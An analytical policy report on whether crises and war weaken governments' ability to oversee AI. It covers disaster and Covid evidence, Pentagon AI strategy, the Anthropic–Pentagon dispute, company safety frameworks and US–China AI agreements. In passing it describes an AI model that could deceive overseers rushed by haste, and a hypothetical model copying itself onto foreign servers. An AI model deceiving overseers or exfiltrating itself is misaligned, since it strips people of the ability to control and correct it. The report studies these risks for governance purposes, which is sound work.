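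One check on the index compared it with the results of an experiment in which other researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see how many would come back. About 60% did, after an average of 228 days. Among countries with similar incomes, a country one point higher on the index (which runs from about −2.3 to 3) returned 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them about 69 days sooner.

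Capacity is much harder to separate from wealth. The index has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person, so the two share about 62% of their variation. Rich countries can pay for good officials, and good officials probably help countries become rich. Democracy is easier to separate from capacity, since Singapore is among the 25 highest scorers without being a full democracy. Trust is difficult to separate because people trust honest and competent officials, and officials find their work easier when people trust them.

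The index has two drawbacks for questions about AI. According to Our World in Data's *About this data* (2026), the published series still ended in 2015, so it can't show whether recent crises have weakened governments. It is also a general score, and a state could collect taxes well while employing nobody who can test an AI model.

### Deaths in natural disasters

Earthquakes strike well-run and badly run countries alike, so they are a useful test of whether better government reduces deaths. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared annual deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions, such as the rule of law and control of corruption, also had fewer deaths. The Australian news site Crikey quotes Kahn's estimate that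 a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000, or between seven and eight fewer per million people.

Crikey also compares two 2010 earthquakes. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed an estimated 300,000 people in Haiti, while a far stronger magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 550 in Chile. Building rules and their enforcement explain part of the difference in deaths. But estimates of Haiti's toll vary widely, and the earthquake there struck close to the crowded capital.

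*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol, 2021) reviews the studies that followed Kahn's. Most find that badly governed countries suffer more, though a few find no clear effect or the opposite. Tol points out that the database most of them use records only disasters that do substantial harm. A flood held back by a dike never enters the data, so the studies miss some of what capable governments achieve. Tol adds that causation may also run the other way, because disasters slow economic growth and may increase corruption.

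Tol's own analysis uses taxes as a measure of state capacity and examines separately whether an extreme event does any harm and how much it does. Countries with larger public sectors are better at preventing harm altogether, while those that raise more of their revenue from income tax are better at limiting it. Prevention makes the bigger difference. This is relevant to AI because a government may be unable to limit the damage once people have lost control of a system.

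However, comparing Chile with Haiti doesn't show what happens when one country's government gets weaker. Across 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008, year-to-year changes in income and institutions affected the number of deaths only through the frequency and severity of floods. A likely reason is that dikes and drains keep working for years after the engineers who built them have left. AI oversight has nothing that lasts this long, because a test that worked on last year's model may miss the dangers of this year's. Losing the testers could therefore do harm within months.

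### Covid-19

A pandemic is a closer comparison than an earthquake because it can be new, fast and international. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Official counts missed many infections, so the researchers used estimates based on deaths, hospital records and antibody surveys. They adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as altitude, season and income, and adjusted the death rate among infected people for age and other health risks.

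They then tested 28 possible explanations for the adjusted rates, one at a time. Testing so many makes a false positive likely, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by 28 and accepted only results that chance would produce less than about once in 550 tests.

Pandemic preparedness scores had no meaningful link to infections or deaths, and neither did general measures of government effectiveness and state fragility. In 2019, the United States ranked first in the best-known scoring system, the Global Health Security Index. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but low adjusted rates of infection and death.

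Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries had fewer infections if their people trusted the government, and fewer still if they trusted one another. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that, if trust was the cause, infections worldwide would have been 13% lower had people in every country trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40% lower had they trusted one another at least as much as Danes do. Neither kind of trust was linked to the share of infected people who died.

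This result is weaker evidence against the importance of state capacity than it looks. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for income before testing government effectiveness. Income and capacity are closely related, so the adjustment probably removed some of capacity's effect. Some of the trust surveys also took place during the pandemic, so a good response may have produced trust rather than the reverse. Bollyky and colleagues call their work exploratory, and they left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

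Better-prepared countries may also have looked worse because they counted more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* finds that countries with better preparedness and more effective governments tended to have more complete data. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for under-reporting and age, and found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths. According to the GHS Index website, some of these researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index and so had an interest in the result.

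Whether preparedness appears to have helped also depends on when deaths are measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger EU countries, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates (−0.55). The early correlation may simply reflect the virus reaching some well-prepared countries first.

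The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests how both sides could be partly right. It analysed 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The scores mostly reflected the broad difference between richer and poorer countries. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which differ in income but both have capable governments by world standards. General preparedness scores would probably do little to predict which of them could handle an AI emergency better.

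The counting problem would affect AI too. A government with a good system for reporting AI accidents will record more of them than a government with none, and critics may take the higher count as a sign of failure. Public trust may matter less than it did for Covid-19, because slowing the virus required millions of people to change their behaviour, while routine AI oversight needs the cooperation of a few companies. Trust would become more important if a government had to tell people to stop using a system they depended on.

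### When war builds states

Crises sometimes strengthen governments. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers built modern states largely because they had to pay for wars. Funding an army required taxes, and collecting taxes required records, officials and some bargaining with taxpayers. The United States expanded its tax system in a similar way, but much faster, during the Second World War. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and the broader tax remained in place after the war.

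The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson argue that a foreign threat should strengthen the state and a civil conflict should weaken it. When a government builds a tax office, its opponents may later control it. Every group still gains from a stronger state if everyone expects the revenue to go on a common interest, such as defence against an invader. But if each group expects the others to spend the revenue on their own supporters, none wants to build a tax office that its rivals could use.

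Long-run data fit the first half of this prediction. In *An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018*, O'Reilly and Murphy (2022) find that a history of warfare predicts greater capacity, as earlier researchers also found. But this comparison favours the winners, because states that no longer exist have no capacity to measure. Tilly counted about 500 separate political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, and many of those that disappeared had lost wars.

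Some countries that went through war between 1975 and 2015 lost state capacity, while others gained it. On Hanson and Sigman's index, scores fell most in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq, all of which except Venezuela had suffered civil war or invasion. But Uganda, Rwanda and Nicaragua, which also had civil wars in this period, were among the five countries whose scores rose most. They started from low scores, and their postwar governments had decades to rebuild. The AI transition may be too short for that kind of recovery.

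A foreign threat during the transition could strengthen AI oversight if the public and the main political parties see oversight as a common interest. In a divided country, each party may fear what the other would do with a powerful AI regulator. War also builds the parts of the state that help win wars, so a frightened legislature would readily pay to keep spies out of AI companies, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but would have less obvious reasons to pay for a team whose job is to find grounds for delay.

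### What AI oversight requires

A government that wants to prevent a dangerous release needs access to the model and technical staff who can recognise a problem. It also has to hear about incidents that happen inside companies or after release, and somebody must have the legal power to stop the release or withdraw the model.

Oversight can fail at any of four steps. Officials must get enough access, recognise a fault, and report it in time to the right person, who must then act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has a 90% chance of success. Officials then stop about 66% of dangerous releases (0.9⁴). If a crisis removes half the testers and cuts the chance of recognising a fault to 45%, they stop about 33%, even though the law has not changed.

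The table compares three public bodies that examine advanced AI. Their staff and budgets can change within months, while their legal powers usually change more slowly.

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | Voluntary agreements with companies | None of its own |
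| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Voluntary agreements with companies | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not model testers | Legal power to demand information and access | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

Britain has many specialists but no legal power to make companies cooperate. The EU's law gives it strong powers, which it has been able to use against the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but its office also has to run much of the rest of the law. The United States has most of the leading companies outside China, but its centre had the smallest budget of the three and depends on those companies' consent. A company might cooperate in a calm year and stop when it is racing a rival or when the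 government wants it to hurry.

The American centre also shows that oversight can weaken without an international crisis. In early 2025 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, dismissed dozens of recent hires as part of general cuts to the federal workforce. The government then renamed the centre, previously the US AI Safety Institute, and shifted its mission towards security and competitiveness. A few months earlier, the British government had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute. Security work can reveal dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but it need not include research on whether a system will obey the people who built it.

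### Three American state laws

Three American states have passed laws that fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks in a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar publication rules and requires incident reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

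These laws suit a state with few experts because companies write the frameworks, run the tests and report the incidents. But the state still needs someone who can read the reports and notice what is missing. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main experience is with fires, floods and earthquakes, and the attorney general brings any court case. New York is creating an office for this purpose within its Department of Financial Services, which is used to examining banks and insurers. Neither state had a large team of AI testers when it passed its law, and both must compete for testers with companies that pay far more.

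Illinois's audits would give the state a second opinion without requiring it to hire a large staff. But an auditor who relies on a developer for income may be lenient to keep its business, as the agencies that rated mortgage investments were before the 2008 financial crisis. A state would still need at least a few experts to judge whether an audit was any good.

The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.005%, compared with 3%, or $600 million, under the EU's law. A $1 million fine may persuade a company to file its reports, since filing costs little, but it is unlikely to persuade the company to delay an important model. The laws also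 rely on reports, audits and fines rather than on a licence that a regulator could refuse.

AI could help a small office read reports and run tests, but officials would still have to act on what they learn. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the flagged firms did not exist, but the department was still slow and inconsistent in dealing with them because it had no clear procedure for following up the warnings. An overseer that relied on AI would also have to worry about faults in its own tools, especially if it bought them from a company it was supposed to check.

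### When a capable state is the danger

State capacity helps a government carry out its decisions, including reckless ones, so a stronger state is not always safer. The Soviet Union needed great administrative ability to build Mayak and to run a secret biological weapons programme across many sites.

A government can also use its capacity against its own people. Bullock and colleagues apply an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the despotic Leviathan, one too strong for society to restrain. A country stays in it only while the state and society grow stronger together, with citizens demanding effective government but resisting its excesses. The balance is never secure, because both usually want more power.

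Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, which is why they keep registers of births and require companies to publish accounts. AGI could let officials follow everyone's behaviour in real time, which would help them catch criminals and dissidents. But if powerful AI spread widely, private groups could coordinate and act on a scale a government could not match, and people might stop relying on the state. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, such as tools that protect privacy, and keeping people in charge of important official decisions.

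They do not estimate how likely either outcome is. Their historical evidence also covers changes over generations, so it may be a poor guide to a transition that lasts a few years. But their argument explains why a single score for state capacity is not enough, since a government needs to be able to stop a dangerous AI project, and courts, legislators and journalists need to be able to stop the government.

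A crisis could weaken a government's ability to oversee AI. Emergency powers and secrecy make it harder to challenge the government's own projects. If civilian experts also leave for military work, the AI regulator will become weaker while the security service becomes stronger. An index of state capacity like Hanson and Sigman's might show little change, or even an improvement, because military spending raises the score as well as good administration.

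Some protection against AI failures does not require a more powerful central government. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience, the ability to withstand such failures and recover from them. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and there may be too little time to stop them. Adding AI agents to power grids and banks makes those systems faster and more complicated, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal.

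Jackson argues that this changes what it means to win an AI race. A country that develops advanced AI first gains something each year, rather than the whole benefit at once, and loses part of it to accidents, misuse and disruption. As an invented example, suppose advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first starts immediately but loses 40 a year to failures, while the second starts two years later and loses only 20 a year. Eight years after the first country starts, each has gained 480, and from then on the second is ahead.

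This gives a government a selfish reason to invest in safety even if it distrusts its rivals, and that reason should still appeal to it in a crisis. The reason is weaker if the first country could use its two-year lead to disable the other, or if leaders expect a war before the eighth year.

Cities, companies and households can also build resilience while the national government is distracted. A hospital can keep paper procedures in case its AI system fails, and an electricity company can make sure its engineers can run the grid by hand. Jackson cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature rules for governing AI agents, so companies could do much more. But Jackson is mainly concerned with incidents much smaller than a national catastrophe. Paper procedures would not protect a hospital's patients from an engineered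 pathogen, and manual controls help only if people can still take a system offline.

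## Military and company decisions about AI under wartime pressure

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American companies were by then building the world's most capable AI systems, and the US military was using some of them. If a crisis makes officials and executives careless with AI, there should be cases around that time where they loosened a safeguard, cited war or a rival as the reason, and people then acted differently. Stated reasons are weak evidence alone, because national security is also a convenient excuse, so it helps to check whether the war or the decision came first.

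### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued the order on January 9 in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

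In AI research, "alignment" means making a system follow human intentions. Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere he used "align" to mean making policies consistent, so he may have meant only agreement among the Pentagon's offices. Either way, he wanted staff to choose speed when in doubt.

The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate, along with slow contracting and refusals to share data. Under the memo, staff should weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech three days after the memo, Hegseth said that such barriers now counted as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the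 memo mentions no controls to make up for the ones the board waives.

Hegseth also set a target for the military to be able to use the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made a supplier's ability to meet this target a main criterion for buying its models. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". Seven leading projects, including one on AI agents that help manage battles, had six months for a first demonstration.

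There were good reasons to hurry some of this. An army using a year-old model may face faults that a newer one has fixed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. But they argue that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it buys, and that soldiers will avoid a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied. The Pentagon similarly argued in its own 2022 policy that people adopt AI faster when they have grounds to trust it.

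The results so far are mixed. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. But Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations and made no statement about the projects' progress. Hegseth had promised in January that staff would have Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by the end of that month, but the Air Force's Personnel Center's launch notice is dated September 1. In June a presidential memorandum repeated the demand for new models within a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but assigned no office or money to ensure this.

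A month can be long enough for a careful check if testers start early. The 30 days run from a model's public release, and a company could give the military a copy weeks before that. Starting early would be the safer way to hurry, as it was with the Covid-19 vaccines, but it requires testers. In February 2026, the Pentagon office responsible for the safe use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

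The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also examined the separate office that oversees weapons testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes staff who had more weapons to cover than they could handle, including some outside their expertise. Figures from Senator Warren's office (2026) show that civilian posts were cut from 126 to 30 while the programmes to oversee fell only from 265 to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. Hegseth ordered these cuts in May 2025, well before the AI strategy. His stated aim was to remove redundant work, and he did not give war or China as the reason.

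A reorganisation may matter as much as the staff cuts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, reports that the Pentagon's AI office, which also leads on responsible use, began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. The same under secretary set up the Barrier Removal Board, so one official is now responsible for both speed and caution, an arrangement that worked badly in the medical emergencies. Hegseth's memo is the clearest case of a senior official accepting more risk from AI because of a race. How much danger it added depends on which tests the board has waived and what those tests would have found.

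### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule led to a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction. Anthropic removed most of them but kept those two.

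Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the military. A Pentagon spokesman said publicly that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement. But the main American rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, not law, so a defence secretary could relax them and the newly permitted uses would still be "lawful".

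Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger or as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war began the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

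Michael argued in four pages that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. He also wrote that the company wanted an approval role in military decisions, and that it had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations". He later explained that the approval role meant having to call Anthropic for permission to go beyond one of its two limits. Anthropic replied that it cannot access or change a model after delivering it, and that the military tests each new version before using it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use Michael cited.

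Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's case more persuasively than Michael's memo did. (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to the Trump administration.) Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a phone call. This is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker one to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department.

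Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

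The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On September 25 it ruled two to one that it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. The California judgment does not cancel this ruling because the two courts applied different laws.

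On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

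The ultimatum and the ban both came before the war, so the fighting did not cause them, although officials may have known war was coming. The war helped the government in court. It did not stop officials from working with Anthropic when that suited them, and from April several agencies discussed using Anthropic's next model, Mythos, to defend computer networks.

The disputed limits are on what the military may do with a model, and have little to do with how carefully a developer tests it. But other companies have now seen how refusing the Pentagon can harm a company, and the next request might concern testing.

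### Targeting in the Iran war

Maven, a system the Pentagon began in 2017, picks out objects of military interest in images and video. Kane and Chaudhry report that the version US Central Command used against Iran came from the software company Palantir and included Claude. The system helped staff produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

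A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If, for illustration, 50 people were on duty at all times to check them, each target would get 72 minutes of one person's time, or 144 minutes at half the pace. Staff may have prepared many of the targets months earlier and had much longer to check them. But a building's use can change in those months, so somebody has to look again before the strike.

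One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The cause is less certain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any. He and the military say that people make the final decisions.

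Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the Central Intelligence Agency had relied on old maps. AI could make such mistakes more common if it produces targets faster than people can check them, as the officials' accounts imply it does. An investigation would have to establish how long anyone spent on the Minab target and whether people would have caught the error in a slower campaign.

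Even if the worst reports are right, Minab is evidence of haste in using AI and only indirect evidence about loss of control. Nobody has suggested that Maven or Claude acted against its operators' intentions, or that the operators were unable to stop it. Minab is relevant to loss of control because haste weakens human oversight. A person who has no time to question an AI system's suggestions is unlikely to catch its mistakes, and even less likely to catch deliberate deception.

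### Safety promises that depend on competitors

AI companies write their own rules for handling dangerous models, and some of these rules allow weaker precautions if competitors don't take similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to avoid adding meaningfully to the overall danger. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its own adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

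These exceptions make some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's unguarded model, guarding a second model achieves less. The exceptions make less sense for loss of control, because each badly controlled system could cause a disaster on its own, so a second careless developer can add almost as much danger as the first. They also let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest, even if nobody else wanted to race.

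On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known promise, to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and would consider a delay if it were leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The change came on the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, but Anthropic attributed it to competitors' progress and the lack of federal rules on AI safety.

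In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to examine OpenAI's models now had days. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed pressure to release models before rivals did. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which may be true, but some faults take time to find however fast the tests run.

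### Geopolitics and ordinary commerce

Google is the clearest example of a company that cited world politics when loosening a safeguard. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The table lists this decision with others that loosened a safeguard or penalised a company for setting limits.

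| Date | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week | A launch date, according to the press |
| February 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge | Competition between countries |
| May 2025 | Pentagon cuts its weapons-testing office | Redundant work |
| January 2026 | Pentagon orders faster use of AI | A military race |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training | Competitors and a lack of federal rules |
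| February 27, 2026 | Pentagon moves to blacklist Anthropic | Military control over its own tools |

All six decisions came before the war with Iran, so the war cannot explain them. An expected conflict with China might explain some of the government's decisions. The companies' decisions about training and testing look mostly commercial. OpenAI, for example, would still have had a launch date for GPT-4o if the United States and China had been close allies.

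Geopolitics affects the companies indirectly in two ways, the first of which is through regulation. American officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to impose common safety rules, and without common rules each company has to worry about what the others will do. Anthropic cited the lack of such rules as a reason for weakening its own promise. Calmer relations between the two countries might therefore affect company behaviour, but slowly and only if Congress acted.

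The second route is military buying. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, warns that the Pentagon's new terms conflict with the limits AI companies usually place on their products, and suggests that some companies might need separate military and civilian versions. This pressure is probably modest for now. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small part of the company's income. The pressure would grow if the military became a larger customer or if the government threatened more often to blacklist companies.

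### Calls for restraint

People in the industry still asked for limits during the war. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

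In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give testers months to do work that the *Financial Times* found they were doing in days. Amodei opposes a general pause.

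Critics attacked these ideas from both sides. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A regulator with few experts would find that very hard to show, particularly for a kind of failure that had never happened before.

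The executives' position fits their own competitor clauses. They will not slow down alone, but they say they would if everyone had to, which is how players behave in a stag hunt. That is easy to say while no law requires it, and the proposals were still only proposals in early December. The letter and the plan were responses to AI systems doing more and more of the work of building AI, and seem to owe little to the war. They are evidence that people can call for restraint during a war, as American officials also did when they discussed an emergency AI channel with China, but not that war encourages restraint.

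In one case, fear for national security did lead officials to ask for caution. The *New York Times* reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work to go through a small team in contact with it, according to a summary by Digg (December 2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse of their models, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because people elsewhere may make the same discoveries.

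The NSA's request is almost the reverse of Hegseth's memo, although both came from the same department in the same year. This is probably because broken encryption would expose American banks and military messages immediately, while a poorly tested model offers the military an advantage and might never visibly fail. Security officials may therefore be most cautious about AI abilities that threaten their own country's secrets, and less cautious about a loss of control that they consider speculative. The NSA could also use the same weaknesses in encryption to read other countries' messages. A pause on the NSA's terms would slow the research, but it would also put an intelligence agency in charge of part of AI development.

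## AI agreements among rivals and strained allies

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They were still in a trade dispute, and the American war with Iran had sharply reduced traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Fragmentation therefore does not rule out every deal between rivals, though this one requires very little of either government.

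### The September agreement

After Chinese president Xi Jinping's three-day state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentences, but used "AI" where the White House used "SI".

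President Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred name for all AI, not only for systems far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American term, according to the Chinese news service 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问答记者问* (2026). The difference becomes a problem when an official has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

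Neither government has given that official much help. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. At talks before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts only for incidents that threaten national security. By mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An annex to the Cold War hotline agreement, by contrast, specified the cable route and the equipment at each end.

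These details would matter in an emergency. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto servers abroad. California law requires the company to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no link to Beijing. Someone in Washington would then have to hear about it, judge it serious, get permission to reveal it and know which Chinese office would answer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings. The treaty that followed Chernobyl went further and required countries to send them.

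### The November summit

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than the incident channel because it could help prevent an accident. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

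Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The clearest result on AI was a pledge about its military use. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the pledge both as requiring that people be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, since it would allow an AI system to choose targets once a person had started the operation.

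The pledge extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both armies probably give up little by making it, because generals do not want to lose command of their own forces. The word "involved" is also weak, since it would cover an officer who approves targets too fast to question them.

Trump and Xi disagreed openly on wider rules. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

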